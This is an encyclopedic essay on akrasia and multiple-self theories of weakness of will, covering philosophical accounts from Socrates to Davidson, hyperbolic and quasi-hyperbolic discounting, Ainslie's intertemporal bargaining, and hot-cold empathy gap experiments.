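# Multiple-self and competing-motivation models of weakness of will

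## Akrasia and the idea of several selves in one person

Weakness of will is the everyday name for failing to do what one thinks best or has decided to do. Suppose a woman sets her alarm for six so that she can finish a thesis chapter before work. When it rings, she turns it off and sleeps until eight. Nobody stopped her getting up, and even as she pressed the button she thought that getting up would be better. People often talk about such a case as if it involved two people, one who set the alarm and one who turned it off. Multiple-self models develop this idea into a theory that explains a person's choices by two or more parts, each with its own preferences or values. Rival theories assume a single self and attribute the behaviour to costs, uncertainty or a changed judgement.

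The woman's act is an example of akrasia (Greek for "lack of mastery"), which means acting freely and intentionally against what one judges, at the time, to be the better course. The philosopher Alfred Mele's definition, which Tappolet quotes in *Self-control and Akrasia*, also requires that the agent hold the judgement consciously and think the reasons against the act sufficient. Her act would not be akratic if she hit the button in her sleep, because she would not be doing it intentionally. Nor would it be akratic if she decided at six that she needed the rest more than the chapter, because she would be acting on her new judgement. If a sleeping pill kept her from getting up, she would not be free, and her case would be closer to compulsion.

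The line between akrasia and compulsion matters because people blame each other for akrasia. Tappolet points out that it would be unfair to hold someone responsible for an act caused by an irresistible urge. But an observer can't easily tell whether someone was unable to resist an urge or just didn't resist it. An example from Neil Levy, in the Brains Blog's roundtable *Empirically-Informed Approaches to Weakness of Will*, suggests a rough test, which is whether an incentive would have changed what the person did. In his example, a woman watches television when she thinks she ought to be writing, but she would have written if someone had paid her to. By this test, the sleeper was able to get up if she would have done so for fifty pounds.

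Self-control is whatever a person does that brings action into line with a standing judgement or plan when a temptation is present. Some of it happens well beforehand. Precommitment means restricting or penalising one's own later options, as the woman does when she puts the alarm on the far side of the room. Bermúdez, in *Self-Control, Decision Theory, and Rationality*, mentions handing one's car keys to a friend and agreeing to forfeit money for a missed workout. How anyone controls herself at the moment when the temptation is what she most wants is a separate puzzle. None of these definitions settles which side is the sensible or the virtuous one. In the philosopher Donald Davidson's best-known example, a man in bed remembers that he has not brushed his teeth, judges that all things considered he would do better to stay where he is, and gets up and brushes them anyway.

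Philosophers long used "akrasia" and "weakness of will" for the same thing, but Holton distinguishes them in *How Is Strength of Will Possible?* He defines a resolution as an intention meant partly to withstand inclinations that the person expects to have, and weakness of will as the unreasonable revision of a resolution under pressure from those inclinations. A man who thinks that every argument favours giving up meat, but eats it without ever having resolved to stop, is akratic but not weak-willed. Someone can also be weak-willed without being akratic, as when she resolves to get up early but persuades herself at six that staying in bed is better. Reasonable revisions don't count as weakness of will, such as when someone resolves on a whim to go two days without water and drinks after one.

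Holton thinks the second pattern is the usual one. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he argues from empirical evidence in *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* that people who give in to ordinary temptation typically change their judgement as they do so, while addicts often break a resolution and act against their judgement at the same time. If that is right, strict akrasia is rarer than the attention philosophers give it suggests, and a theory of divided selves has to explain changes of mind as well as open conflict. Holton also used to claim that ordinary speakers use "weakness of will" to mean only breaking a resolution. Holton and May (2010) withdrew that claim in *What in the world is weakness of will?* after Mele's surveys and some experiments of their own. Although acting against judgement and breaking a resolution are distinct, speakers seem to count both towards weakness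 of will, with neither sufficient alone, and whether the act is morally good or bad also matters.

### From Socrates to Davidson

Socrates thought akrasia impossible. In Plato's *Protagoras* (translated 1924), he examines the common opinion that passion, pleasure or fear can drag a man's knowledge about like a slave. He first gets the holders of this opinion to agree that when they call a pleasure bad, they mean only that it brings pain later or deprives them of greater pleasures. Good and pleasant are then two names for one thing, so he substitutes one for the other. "He did what he knew to be bad because pleasure overcame him" becomes "he did what he knew to be bad because good overcame him", which is ridiculous unless it means that he accepted a greater evil to get a lesser good. Nobody who saw their sizes correctly would choose this, so the man must have seen them wrongly. Socrates explains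 that near pleasures look larger than distant ones, just as near objects do. He concludes that the man lacked an art of measurement and that his trouble was "ignorance in the highest degree".

On this account the sleeper has one scale of value and misreads it. The swap of names works only if every good lies on that scale, and Bermúdez notes that scholars still disagree about whether Socrates believed this or adopted it only for the sake of argument. A second gap is that knowing the truth may not change how things appear. A traveller can know that the far tower is taller and still see the near one as taller. If appearances of value work the same way, the near pleasure could keep looking larger, and keep moving the sleeper, even while she judges correctly.

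R. M. Hare reached Socrates' conclusion in the twentieth century by a different argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* lays out. For Hare, to judge "I ought to get up" is to accept a command addressed to oneself, and anyone who sincerely accepts such a command obeys it if she can. Someone who stays in bed therefore either could not get up or meant by "ought" only that other people would say she should. Both happen, but neither seems to fit J. L. Austin's description of helping himself to two portions of ice cream at a college dinner, possibly against his principles, and doing it "with calm and even with finesse".

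Plato gave the opposite answer in Book IV of the *Republic*, which Shorey translated for *Plato in Twelve Volumes* (1930). He argues from the principle that the same part of a thing cannot act in opposite ways towards the same object at the same time. An archer can push the bow away and draw it near at once because a different hand does each. Some thirsty people refuse to drink. Thirst as such is a desire for drink, not for good drink, so thirst cannot be what holds them back. Plato concludes that another part of the soul restrains them, which he calls reason, and he assigns the thirst to appetite.

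Plato uses the story of Leontius to add a third part to the soul, spirit, which is the part that gets angry. Walking up from the Piraeus, Leontius noticed corpses at the place of execution. He wanted to look, but he also felt disgust and covered his head. In the end he ran up to them wide-eyed and told his eyes to take their fill. He was angry with his own desire, so anger is not another desire of that sort. It is also distinct from reason, since small children are full of anger long before they can reason. Plato says that spirit normally sides with reason in the "factions" of the soul.

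The remark that thirst is for drink alone is important to the argument. In the *Protagoras*, every desire involved an estimate of good, which better measurement could correct. A desire that involves no such estimate cannot be corrected this way and can oppose knowledge directly. The principle about opposites is less convincing, because it could multiply parts without end. A buyer may want a house for its garden and not want it for its price, but one mind can weigh both, so there is no need to divide her soul. Showing that the parts are real requires evidence that the motives work separately, for instance that they respond to different things or appear at different ages. Plato's point about children is evidence of this kind, and it is a better argument than his example of the archer.

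Davidson restated the puzzle in 1970 as three claims, each of which looked to him close to self-evident:

- If a person wants to do one thing more than another, and believes herself free to do either, she will do the first if she does either intentionally.
- If she judges that one thing would be better than another, she wants to do it more.
- People sometimes act akratically.

The first two claims together seem to rule out the third. Davidson's solution is to distinguish a judgement made "all things considered" from an unconditional one. To judge that getting up is better, all things considered, is to judge that a body of reasons supports getting up, much as a falling barometer supports a forecast of rain. The falling barometer doesn't logically entail that it will rain, since a red sky may support the opposite forecast. Action corresponds to the unconditional judgement, "this is better".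 The sleeper can therefore hold that her reasons favour getting up and judge unconditionally that staying in bed is better, without contradicting herself. She is still irrational, because she breaks the rule that one should act on what all one's reasons, taken together, support.

Under Davidson's solution, it is still impossible to judge unconditionally that getting up is better and yet stay in bed. For this reason Tappolet lists him among those who deny strict akrasia, although his paper persuaded most philosophers that akratic actions occur.

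In 1982 Davidson went further and proposed a partitioned mind. The sleeper's wish for rest is a reason for staying in bed, which she has weighed and judged insufficient. The wish also causes her to ignore her rule about acting on her best judgement, though it is not a reason for ignoring that rule. Davidson held that when one mental state causes another without being a reason for it, the two belong to different divisions of the mind. Such a division need not contain a little person. In a passage that Grünbaum quotes in *Does Freudian Theory Resolve "The Paradoxes of Irrationality"?*, Davidson defines the parts by function, using the concepts of reason and cause. Grünbaum asks why, in that case, Davidson began the same paper by likening parts of the mind to people.

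John Heil objects that akrasia needs no partition, because a desire can be stronger than the rank its owner gives it. *Davidson on Irrationality and Division* reports this objection and disputes it. Heil seems right about the bare possibility of akrasia, since a gap between strength and rank is enough to describe the sleeper. Whether separate mechanisms produce that gap is a question for experiment. In the Brains Blog roundtable, Zina Ward similarly warns that any account that relies on partitions is only as sound as those partitions.

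### Utility, delay, reward and value

Multiple-self theories take their vocabulary from two bodies of mathematics. Decision theory begins with the utility function, which assigns higher numbers to outcomes the agent prefers. When outcomes are uncertain, expected utility is the sum of each outcome's number multiplied by its probability, so an even chance of an outcome worth 10 or an outcome worth 0 has an expected utility of 5. A maximizer is an agent whose choices can all be described as getting the most of one fixed utility function, whether or not she calculates anything. No such function fits an agent who chooses tea over coffee, coffee over water and water over tea when nothing else has changed.

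The economic version of this framework assumes that preference, choice and utility always match. Nora Heinzelmann, another contributor to the roundtable, points out that one therefore cannot even say that an agent chose one thing while valuing another more. Because the sleeper chose sleep, sleep must have had the higher utility, so her choice cannot be described as akratic. To represent akrasia, a theorist can let the sleeper's utilities change between evening and morning, or give her more than one set of utilities.

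Changing utilities are usually explained by discounting, in which a reward's value falls the longer it is delayed. The standard test offers a choice between a smaller, sooner reward and a larger, later one. Many people would choose $10 today over $11 tomorrow but, as Bermúdez observes, would choose $11 in 101 days over $10 in 100 days. Someone who discounts at a constant daily rate cannot make both choices. Someone who discounts hyperbolically can, because the value of a reward rises steeply as it gets close. This allows preference reversal, in which a person prefers the larger, later reward from a distance but the smaller, sooner one close up. Heinzelmann adds that a person may discount different goods at different rates, such as food faster than gold, which can reverse a preference by itself.

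Bermúdez describes the typical case as a sequence. At eleven at night, the woman prefers getting up to work on the chapter over sleeping in. She can take the small trouble of moving the alarm to make sure she gets up, or she can leave the matter open. At six, she prefers to sleep. She may then give in, or she may stick to her plan, which Bermúdez, following the decision theorists, calls resolute choice. Standard theory has trouble with resolute choice because it counts only utilities at the moment of choice, when sleep has the higher utility.

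Reinforcement learning, the theory of how an animal or a machine learns from experience which actions to take, distinguishes reward from value, both of which the word "desire" can cover. Reward is the signal that trains the learner, and value is the learner's estimate of the reward to come. Staying in a warm bed gives immediate reward, while getting up gives almost none but may have high value because of what it leads to. Julia Haas, also in the roundtable, proposes using reward and value instead of desire to explain weakness of will. One advantage is that this distinction allows for an estimate to be out of date, and for two learners trained by the same reward to estimate the value of the same act differently.

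### Three senses of "many", three degrees of division

A person may be divided across time, as when a woman ranks the same two outcomes differently at eleven at night and at six in the morning. She may be divided between systems at one time, if a habit of silencing alarms and a capacity for planning both affect what she does at 6:00. Or she may be divided between needs, since sleep, food, company and achievement place different demands on her day. These divisions need not match, because one planning system could serve all the needs, and a single need could be served by both a habit and a plan. Agnes Moors, for example, argues in the roundtable that a smoker's struggle is mostly between two goals, such as health and relief from stress, that both work through the same sort of goal-directed process. Most other theorists place the struggle between a habit and a plan.

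The division can also vary in depth. At the shallowest degree, the person has many drives but adds them into one value and acts on the total, giving a certain weight to tiredness and another to the chapter. Such a person is a maximizer with varied tastes. At a deeper degree, separate learners make their own estimates, and a fixed arbiter, which is a rule or mechanism, turns their demands into one action. Haas describes an arbiter that hands control to whichever system is likely to predict most accurately in the situation, regardless of the value it predicts. The planner can then rate getting up higher while the habit controls the action because it is reliable on most mornings. At the deepest degree, the parts act strategically against one another, each forecasting what the others will do and adjusting its own conduct accordingly.

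A coalition is an agent whose choices come from several parts with separate values and can't be described by one fixed utility function. Drives that are simply added together don't form a coalition, however many there are, because their sum is a single utility function. Parts that act strategically do form one, unless they settle on terms so firm that a single function fits everything they do. For separate learners under an arbiter, the answer depends on how the arbiter works. If it only adds their values with constant weights, the person still maximizes a single function and is not a coalition. If it switches control between learners according to familiarity or time pressure, the person ranks the same outcomes differently depending on which learner is in control. She is then a coalition, even though none of her parts acts strategically.

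To distinguish summed drives from an arbiter that switches between learners, an observer has to hold needs and outcomes fixed and see whether the woman's trade-offs change. A change of preference alone is not enough, since a maximizer also eats when hungry and stops when full. If her drives are summed, a given amount of extra sleep is always worth the same amount of progress on the chapter, however the room looks and however the question comes up. If an arbiter switches between learners, that trade-off shifts abruptly with cues, practice or hurry.

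Moors describes a test psychologists use for one such switch. They make the outcome of a learned action worthless and see whether the action continues. If it does, they infer that a habit produced it without regard to the outcome. Moors warns that the action may instead serve some other goal. For example, a person who eats under stress when already full may be eating to calm down.

Putting the alarm across the room does not show that one self is outwitting another, because a single planner who foresaw that her preferences would reverse by morning would do the same. Better evidence of strategy between selves would be a morning self who responds to the evening self's plans. Expecting the alarm to be moved, she might agree to get up today in return for a lie-in tomorrow, or she might change her demands when she learns what the evening self has planned.

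## Successive selves that bargain over time

The psychiatrist George Ainslie has developed the fullest theory of how an evening self and a morning self might deal with each other. He calls it picoeconomics, short for micro-micro-economics, and his website, Picoeconomics, defines it as the study of how conflicting motives interact when each will be dominant at a different time. On his view, anyone who values delayed rewards along a curve of a particular shape will disagree with herself at predictable times, even without two faculties or two brain systems.

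Economists had been close to this idea for some time. In 1956 Robert Strotz showed that people who don't discount at a constant rate have a reason to restrict their own later choices. Laibson, in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, quotes Strotz admitting that he took his annual salary over twelve months instead of nine, although he could have used the interest. In 1979 Jon Elster, a political scientist and philosopher, took Ulysses as his model. Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens without steering towards them, so he told his crew to tie him to the mast.

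The economist Thomas Schelling, best known for his work on nuclear deterrence, applied strategic reasoning to the single person. Ainslie (2012), in *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict “Eyes Open” Self-Control*, cites his 1980 remark that a smoker can behave as if she were two people, one hoping to stay healthy into old age and the other in love with cigarettes. Schelling called managing the second self "self-command" and thought about it much like managing another person. A smoker can precommit by throwing her cigarettes away, or by giving a friend money to keep if she smokes. But the picture of two selves doesn't explain why the self that loves tobacco comes and goes, or how the other self ever wins without such devices, and Ainslie tries to explain both.

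### A curve that reverses preferences

Ainslie started from a finding by the psychologist Richard Herrnstein. Subjects who can draw on two streams of reward divide their choices in proportion to how frequent, large and immediate the rewards are. If the same proportionality governs a single choice, the value of a reward falls roughly in inverse proportion to its delay. Researchers usually write this as

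V = A/(1 + kD)

where A is what the reward would be worth immediately, D is the delay and k measures the person's impatience.

Suppose k is 1 per day for the woman with the thesis, and she can have a reward worth 40 now or one worth 100 in two days. The smaller reward keeps its full value, while the larger is worth 100/(1 + 2), or 33.3, so she takes the 40. Seven days earlier, the smaller reward would have been worth 40/(1 + 7), or 5, and the larger 100/(1 + 9), or 10, so she would have preferred to wait. The seven extra days multiply the smaller reward's denominator by eight and the larger reward's by little more than three. Her preference switches eight hours before the smaller reward is due, when each reward is worth 30 to her.

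An exponential discounter never switches in this way, since each extra day takes the same fraction off both rewards. Socrates would have said that the woman misjudges the sizes of the two rewards and needs an art of measurement. Ainslie's chooser can measure perfectly well. She knows that the second reward is the larger, and for a few hours she wants the first one more anyway. (Some theorists derive the same curve from uncertainty about whether delayed rewards will arrive, in which case a reversal need not be a failing.)

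A single reversal would matter little, but temptations recur. Scott-Kakures, in a review of Ainslie's *Breakdown of Will*, illustrates this with the journals of the novelist John Cheever, who woke at three in the morning with the feelings of a temperance worker and reached for the whiskey bottle each noon. Drinking rewards Cheever every day, so he keeps up the habits and excuses that lead to it. Working in the evening also rewards him, so he keeps making the plans that protect it. Ainslie calls each such set of reward-seeking processes an interest. Cheever's preference for whiskey lasts a few hours, but his interest in it lasts for years because he retains what he has learned about getting it.

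This also explains why one interest has to forestall another. At breakfast Cheever prefers the evening's work, but unless he acts on that preference he will prefer whiskey by noon. An interest in work that led to no precautions would rarely be rewarded. He might give the bottle away, keep his mind off it, cultivate an opposing emotion or make himself a rule. Even pigeons will peck a key whose only effect is to remove a tempting option later. The short-term interest has countermeasures too. A man who has told his friends that he is giving up cigarettes may find himself taking long drives alone in the country, where he can smoke without their seeing him.

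The interests also do not divide into one far-sighted planner and one short-sighted doer. Ainslie gives the example of someone who wants good relations with others in the long run and also wants revenge on a rival. Compared with the first wish, the wish for revenge is an impulse. But revenge takes planning, and she must restrain an urge to strike too early, and perhaps an urge to panic halfway through. The wish for revenge therefore competes with both longer-term and shorter-term interests, which would be hard to explain if planning and impulse belonged to separate faculties with different abilities.

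### Bundling and the prisoner's dilemma

Precommitment settles the choice before temptation arrives. But people also resist a cigarette that is in front of them and that they are free to light, and Ainslie thinks other theories explain this badly. His own explanation begins with bundling, or choosing for a whole series of similar occasions at once. Suppose that once a week for three weeks, the woman faces her choice between 40 now and 100 two days later. The table shows what each reward is worth to her at the time of the first choice.

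| Occasion | Smaller, sooner | Larger, later |
|---|---|---|
| This week | 40.0 | 33.3 |
| Next week | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| The week after | 2.7 | 5.9 |
| Whole series | 47.7 | 49.2 |

She takes the 40 if she considers this week alone, but waits if she must choose one policy for all three weeks. Over two weeks she would still take the small rewards, which would total 45 against 43.3 for waiting. The first small reward is ahead only because it is immediate. The later ones are delayed, so each further week adds more to the total for waiting than to the total for the small rewards.

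Bundling can't change the preference of an exponential discounter. Suppose that she multiplies a reward's value by 0.6 for each day of delay, and that this week's two options are worth 40 and 36 to her now. Each later week's options are worth 0.028 (0.6⁷) times as much as those of the week before. Adding the weeks together therefore multiplies both of this week's values by 1.029, giving totals of 41.2 and 37.0. The ratio between the totals stays the same however many weeks she adds.

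Steep exponential discounting also makes distant rewards almost worthless, which Ainslie illustrates with four rewards of 10, spaced ten units of time apart. He sets the exponential and hyperbolic curves so that the nearest reward is worth 1 on both. The exponential discounter then values all four together at 1.11, and the hyperbolic discounter values them at 2.15. With ten rewards, the exponential total is still 1.11, but the hyperbolic total rises to 3.08. Ainslie also cites experiments in which students and rats chose more patiently when they had to choose for a series at once.

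Outside an experiment, though, nobody makes the woman choose for the whole series at once. She can take the 40 today and plan to wait on the other two occasions. That plan is worth 40 + 10 + 5.9 = 55.9, which is more than either consistent policy. Making an exception "just this once" is therefore the best option each time she chooses, including next week, when she had planned to wait.

Ainslie compares her position to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both do better if both cooperate. Here the players are the woman's successive selves, each of whom would most like to take the small reward while all the others wait. They can cooperate because she doesn't know for certain what she will do next week, and her best evidence is what she does now. If she lapses today, she will expect to lapse again and will have less reason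 to hold out next week.

Whether she should give in today depends on how strongly one lapse predicts later ones. Taking the 40 today gains her 6.7, while waiting on both later occasions instead of giving in is worth 8.2 to her today. If one lapse would convince her that she was going to lapse both times, she would lose more than she gained by taking the 40. If it would only make her somewhat doubtful, she should still take it. In a series of ten weeks, the amount at stake rises to 18.2, and she would lose more than she gained even if a lapse removed only two-fifths of her confidence. Longer series therefore make a rule more likely to hold, as long as she sees the occasions as alike.

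A thought experiment by John Monterosso and Ainslie isolates the role of doubt about future choices. A smoker who is trying to quit craves a cigarette, and an angel tells her that she will smoke a pack a day from tomorrow whatever she does now. Refusing this cigarette then seems pointless. Refusing also seems pointless if the angel tells her instead that after today she will never smoke again, whatever she does now, because one cigarette will do no harm. Abstaining is worth the effort only while her future smoking is in doubt. Ainslie concludes that the cigarette matters as a precedent, because its physical effect on her later choices can't explain the difference.

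### Personal rules and what they cost

A personal rule defines which choices count as precedents for one another. If someone adopts the rule "No drink before nine in the evening," breaking it once would undermine her confidence that she will keep it later. Ainslie thinks willpower consists in this arrangement. In his view, everything that motivates her is an expected reward, discounted and compared with other expected rewards, so she has no separate store of strength to draw on, and the rule changes only how much she expects to lose by drinking early.

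A personal rule is weakest at its boundary. An alcoholic may reason that drinking on New Year's Eve would tell her nothing about the rest of the year. But she could reason the same way about her birthday, a friend's birthday, or Saturdays. The line between some drinking and none is bright, meaning that she can't cross it without noticing or move it a little without giving it up. Someone who overeats has no such line, because she has to eat something, and one diet is easy to exchange for another. Ainslie connects this with figures showing that most smokers eventually quit for good and about half of alcoholics stop, while about 5 per cent of overweight dieters keep the weight off. The comparison is suggestive at best, since hunger and metabolism make it hard to keep weight off however clear the rule is. His example of Orthodox Jews who smoke on other days but never on the Sabbath is stronger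 evidence, because they report that abstaining for the day takes little effort even though their habit is the same.

If Ainslie is right, much of what people call temptation is the search for an exception. Food in the kitchen is as near at ten o'clock as it was at nine, so nearness alone can't explain why someone who resisted it at nine eats it at ten. She may have thought of a reason why tonight doesn't count, such as being on holiday or having been made a special offer. She wouldn't need an excuse if the choice had no consequences beyond itself, and the excuse works only if she can partly believe it. Making such excuses is the nearest thing in ordinary life to the strategic behaviour that distinguishes rival selves from a single planner, because people fit the excuse to the particular rule they made.

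When a person's rule treats each choice as a precedent for many others, a single lapse becomes a precedent too. She then has a motive to overlook the lapse or call it something else, because the rule survives as long as she thinks she has kept it. If she can't avoid noticing, she may stop applying the rule to the situations in which she keeps failing. A smoker might tell herself that she has to smoke after meals, so that she can still trust herself to refuse other cigarettes. In time, her choice to smoke after meals feels to her like a symptom.

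The rule can also work too well. Someone who isn't sure how she will later interpret a borderline case has a reason to stay well away from it, and after a while even coming close may seem like a lapse. Ainslie explains compulsive characters, such as misers and people who can't stop working, in this way. He also argues that a strong will spoils appetite, and *Précis of Breakdown of Will* (Ainslie 2005) lists an inability to exploit emotional rewards among the side effects of willpower. Many pleasures depend on suspense or surprise. A reader who turned to the last page of every detective story would get the solution sooner but enjoy it less, and a person who pursues all her satisfactions by the most efficient route may likewise enjoy them less. Scott-Kakures reports Ainslie's paradoxical conclusion that the better the will becomes at getting rewards, the less reward it finally obtains.

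Some people make a rule of discounting money at a constant rate, as a banker does. Ainslie thinks this can become second nature if the rate isn't so low that the person's underlying discount curve keeps tempting her to break the rule. Her financial choices could then fit a single utility function. On Ainslie's account, this consistency would come from a long-standing bargain among her successive selves, although an economist would see her as a utility maximizer.

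### The beta-delta model

Most economists who study self-control use a simpler curve. Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak introduced it in 1968 to describe a generation that cares more about itself than about its descendants. In 1997 Laibson applied it to one person over time and called it quasi-hyperbolic. Total utility, seen from the present, is

U = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

where u₀ is present utility, u₁ is utility one period from now, and so on. The factor δ discounts each further period at a constant rate. The factor β, which is less than 1, marks down everything that isn't happening now. If β is 0.5 and δ is 0.8 per day, 100 in two days is worth 32 today and loses to 40 now. A week earlier β applied to both rewards, so it made no difference to the comparison, and the 100 was ahead by 64 to 40. The formula thus yields preference reversal while keeping most of the convenient mathematics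 of exponential discounting.

Laibson models the consumer as a series of selves, one for each period, who play a game against each other. Each self chooses what it prefers, given what the later selves will do. An early self can constrain the later ones by putting money where they can't reach it quickly, such as in a pension or a house. Laibson compares such assets to the goose that laid the golden eggs, because trying to get all the benefit at once destroys most of it. He estimates that they made up more than two-thirds of the $28.5 trillion in domestic assets that American households held at the end of 1994. He suggests that easier credit may have lowered saving in the United States, and even made consumers worse off, by removing this constraint on later selves.

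How such selves behave depends on what they expect of one another. O'Donoghue and Rabin compare two extremes in *Doing It Now or Later* (1999). Naive people believe their later selves will share their present preferences, while sophisticated people know exactly how their preferences will change. In one example, a cinema shows films worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 on four successive Saturdays, and a person must miss one of them to write a report. With β at 0.5 and no other discounting, the naive person puts the report off until the last Saturday, each time believing she will write it the following week, and misses the best film. The sophisticated person writes it on the second Saturday because she foresees that she would delay again on the third.

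But foresight can also make things worse. Suppose the person has a ticket for only one of the four films. The naive person holds out until the third Saturday, when a film worth 8 now beats half of 13. The sophisticated person foresees that she would give in on the third Saturday, so on the second she would compare 5 now with half of 8, and go. Because she expects to give in on the second Saturday, on the first she compares 3 now with half of 5, and uses her ticket on the worst film of the month.

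O'Donoghue and Rabin's model differs most from Ainslie's in that today's choice can't serve as a precedent. Their sophisticated person already knows what she will do on every later Saturday, like the smoker whom the angel has told about his future smoking. She can bind her later selves or act before they do, but she can't make a resolution more credible by keeping it. Ainslie objects that people sometimes refuse a temptation after paying attention to it and weighing it again, with every option still open.

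He has other objections to β. Its defenders usually explain the sudden rise in value as the arousal of an appetite or emotion, but people procrastinate over dull tasks and buy houses against their better judgement over periods much longer than arousal can last. Some subjects who preferred $50 in one year to $100 in three years no longer preferred $50 in four years to $100 in six, even though the earliest of these payments was a year away.

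Ainslie's main mathematical objection to beta-delta curves, that bundling choices does little to favour the larger, later rewards, is true only of some of them. If a person chooses each week between 40 now and 100 in two days, with β at 0.5 and δ at 0.8, three weeks of the smaller rewards are worth 45.1 to her and three weeks of the larger ones 40.1. Adding more weeks would never reverse the order. If β is 0.35 and δ is 1, she still takes the 40 in a single choice, because the 100 is worth 35 to her. But over three weeks the smaller rewards are worth 68 and the larger ones 105, so bundling reverses her preference. Ainslie recognises that shallow long-run discounting has this effect, but answers that economists are then assuming the patience that a theory of self-control ought to explain. In his view people are born with steep curves, and adults still show them when the reward is relief from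 an unpleasant noise.

That answer has some force as an account of how children become patient, but it doesn't show that bargaining depends on a purely hyperbolic discount curve. In 2004 Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole built a model of personal rules on beta-delta preferences. They assumed that people remember their past motives imperfectly and have to infer their own willpower from what they did. Their rules work by precedent, much as Ainslie's do. Bargaining seems to require temporary preferences and doubt about oneself, and more than one discount curve can produce temporary preferences.

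Ainslie acknowledges another reason economists resist his theory. In it, knowing all of a person's incentives isn't enough to predict what she will do, because a small change in how she classifies the occasion can turn an abstention into a lapse. He thinks people really are this unpredictable, and that this may be why their choices feel free. The unpredictability also makes the theory hard to test on any one person, since an observer can explain either outcome afterwards by saying how she must have classified the occasion.

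### Whether successive selves can bargain

A bargain normally requires two parties who can make each other offers and retaliate when cheated. The woman's selves never exist at the same time, so Friday's self can't punish Thursday's or get a promise from Saturday's.

Ainslie accepts that a later self has no motive to take revenge on an earlier one, but replies that a loss of confidence poses the same threat. A recovering alcoholic refuses a drink because taking it would damage her present belief that she will stay sober, and without that belief she has little reason to stay sober tonight. The self who is choosing bears this loss at the time of the choice. Ainslie compares this to the way nations have avoided using nuclear weapons without any government above them, because each fears what a single exception would lead to. He adds that the opposed valuations do exist at the same time. She most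 wants the drink when she considers it by itself, but not when she considers it as one of a series, and she can see it both ways within a minute.

Michael Bratman has doubts about the step from today's choice to tomorrow's, and Scott-Kakures thinks these doubts are still pressing. The woman's abstaining yesterday is evidence about what she will do today, but it hardly seems to be a reason for doing it. Someone who consults her past conduct to find out whether she will drink is predicting when she ought to be deciding. Ainslie can answer that the prediction changes what she is deciding about. If she expects to stay sober for the rest of the year, abstaining tonight helps secure that sober year, but if she expects to relapse tomorrow, it achieves almost nothing. Her past conduct is therefore relevant to her reasons, though only through what she believes about the future. On this theory, a person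 who saw herself as a hopeless case would be rational to drink.

The reply therefore saves the mechanism by using the word "bargain" rather loosely. One person makes all the predictions and compares everything on a single scale. Ainslie insists on this single scale, and in the *Précis* he cites the neurophysiologists Peter Shizgal and Kent Conover, who argue that even if separate brain centres handle different rewards, orderly choice requires a circuit that makes those rewards comparable. His theory is still a multiple-self model, because Thursday's self and Saturday's self rank the same outcomes differently and each takes account of what the other will do. These selves are stages of one valuing mechanism. In *The Subjective Experience of Intertemporal Bargaining*, Ainslie (2012) concedes that people experience themselves as basically unitary, and that bundling has had surprisingly little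 recognition if it is as central as he believes.

Strict akrasia is harder for Ainslie to explain. His drinker prefers sobriety in the morning and whiskey at noon, and at noon she does what she then prefers. Scott-Kakures points out that this is inconsistency over time, whereas the akratic person judges that she would do better to abstain even while she is reaching for the bottle. Ainslie answers that her judgement is itself a personal rule, too weak on this occasion to stop her from drinking. He suggests that people describe their rules as beliefs about what is good because a belief seems less open to renegotiation than a policy. That would explain why someone can say sincerely that she shouldn't have a drink and then pour one. But it also makes her best judgement a tactic for serving her long-term interest, and anyone who thinks that such a judgement can be true or false will want a better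 account of it.

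## Two systems: hot and cold, planner and doer

In Ainslie's model, a person's selves exist one after another, so by the time his drinker wants whiskey at noon, the self who preferred to stay sober is in the past. Other psychologists and economists think two processes compete for control at the same time. A hot process responds to appetite, emotion and whatever is in front of the person, while a cold process evaluates consequences. This would make strict akrasia easier to explain, because the drinker could still judge, through the cold process, that she should refuse the drink while the hot process led her to reach for it.

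### Visceral factors and the empathy gap

In *Out of Control*, Loewenstein (1996) attributes the fact that people often knowingly act against their own interest to visceral factors. These include drives such as hunger, thirst and sexual desire, as well as moods, emotions, pain and drug cravings. A visceral factor feels good or bad in itself and also changes how much a person wants some things compared with others. Hunger, for example, makes bread more attractive and a book less so. In Loewenstein's view, a factor that is active now has a disproportionate effect on what people do, which is why an alcoholic who has tasted and smelled one drink finds it hard to stop there.

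People in a cold state also seem to underestimate how much a hot state will change what they want. Loewenstein calls this the hot-cold empathy gap, and he and Ariely review earlier evidence for it in *The Heat of the Moment* (2006). In 1998 Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen asked people to choose a snack for a set time in the future. Those who had just eaten were less likely to choose a high-calorie snack than those who were hungry, although their current hunger had little bearing on how hungry they would be when the snack arrived. In another study, heroin addicts said how much they would value an extra dose a week later. Those who had just received their maintenance dose valued it about half as highly as those still waiting for theirs.

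Ariely and Loewenstein studied sexual arousal in an experiment with 35 male students at Berkeley, who answered questions privately on a laptop, using a scale from 0 for "no" to 100 for "yes". Twenty-four of them answered both in an ordinary state and while aroused, at least a day apart. The average answer to whether they would always use a condom with a new partner whose sexual history they didn't know was 88 in the ordinary state and 69 in the aroused state. For whether they would keep trying to have sex after a date said no, the averages were 20 and 45.

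Arousal did not change the students' knowledge of the risks. Whether aroused or not, they gave an average rating of 92 to the statement that a woman can get pregnant even if the man withdraws. This seems to count against Socrates's view that a tempted person must be ignorant of something. But the students agreed more strongly when aroused that condoms reduce pleasure (78 against 66), so a follower of Socrates could reply that arousal had distorted their measurement of the pleasure at stake.

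The students only said what they would do. As Ariely and Loewenstein acknowledge, the experiment can't show whether the aroused or the unaroused answers were closer to real behaviour. The claim that unaroused men mispredict themselves depends on the aroused answers being closer. Later studies have found the same shift, though usually a smaller one. Crosby (2021) cites two that found weaker intentions to use condoms under arousal, and *Love on the Brain*, a thesis that repeated the experiment with 91 men and women, found a smaller effect.

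Imhoff and Schmidt, in *Sexual Disinhibition under Sexual Arousal*, moved the test into the laboratory. In two experiments, 84 and 86 men and women listened to either erotic or neutral stories. Both men and women said they were more likely to do sexual things they would normally hold back from if they had heard an erotic story. The difference was between 0.5 and 0.9 standard deviations. These figures leave out 35 people whose reported arousal didn't fit the story they had heard. With everyone included, the effect was weaker, and in the second experiment it was no longer statistically significant.

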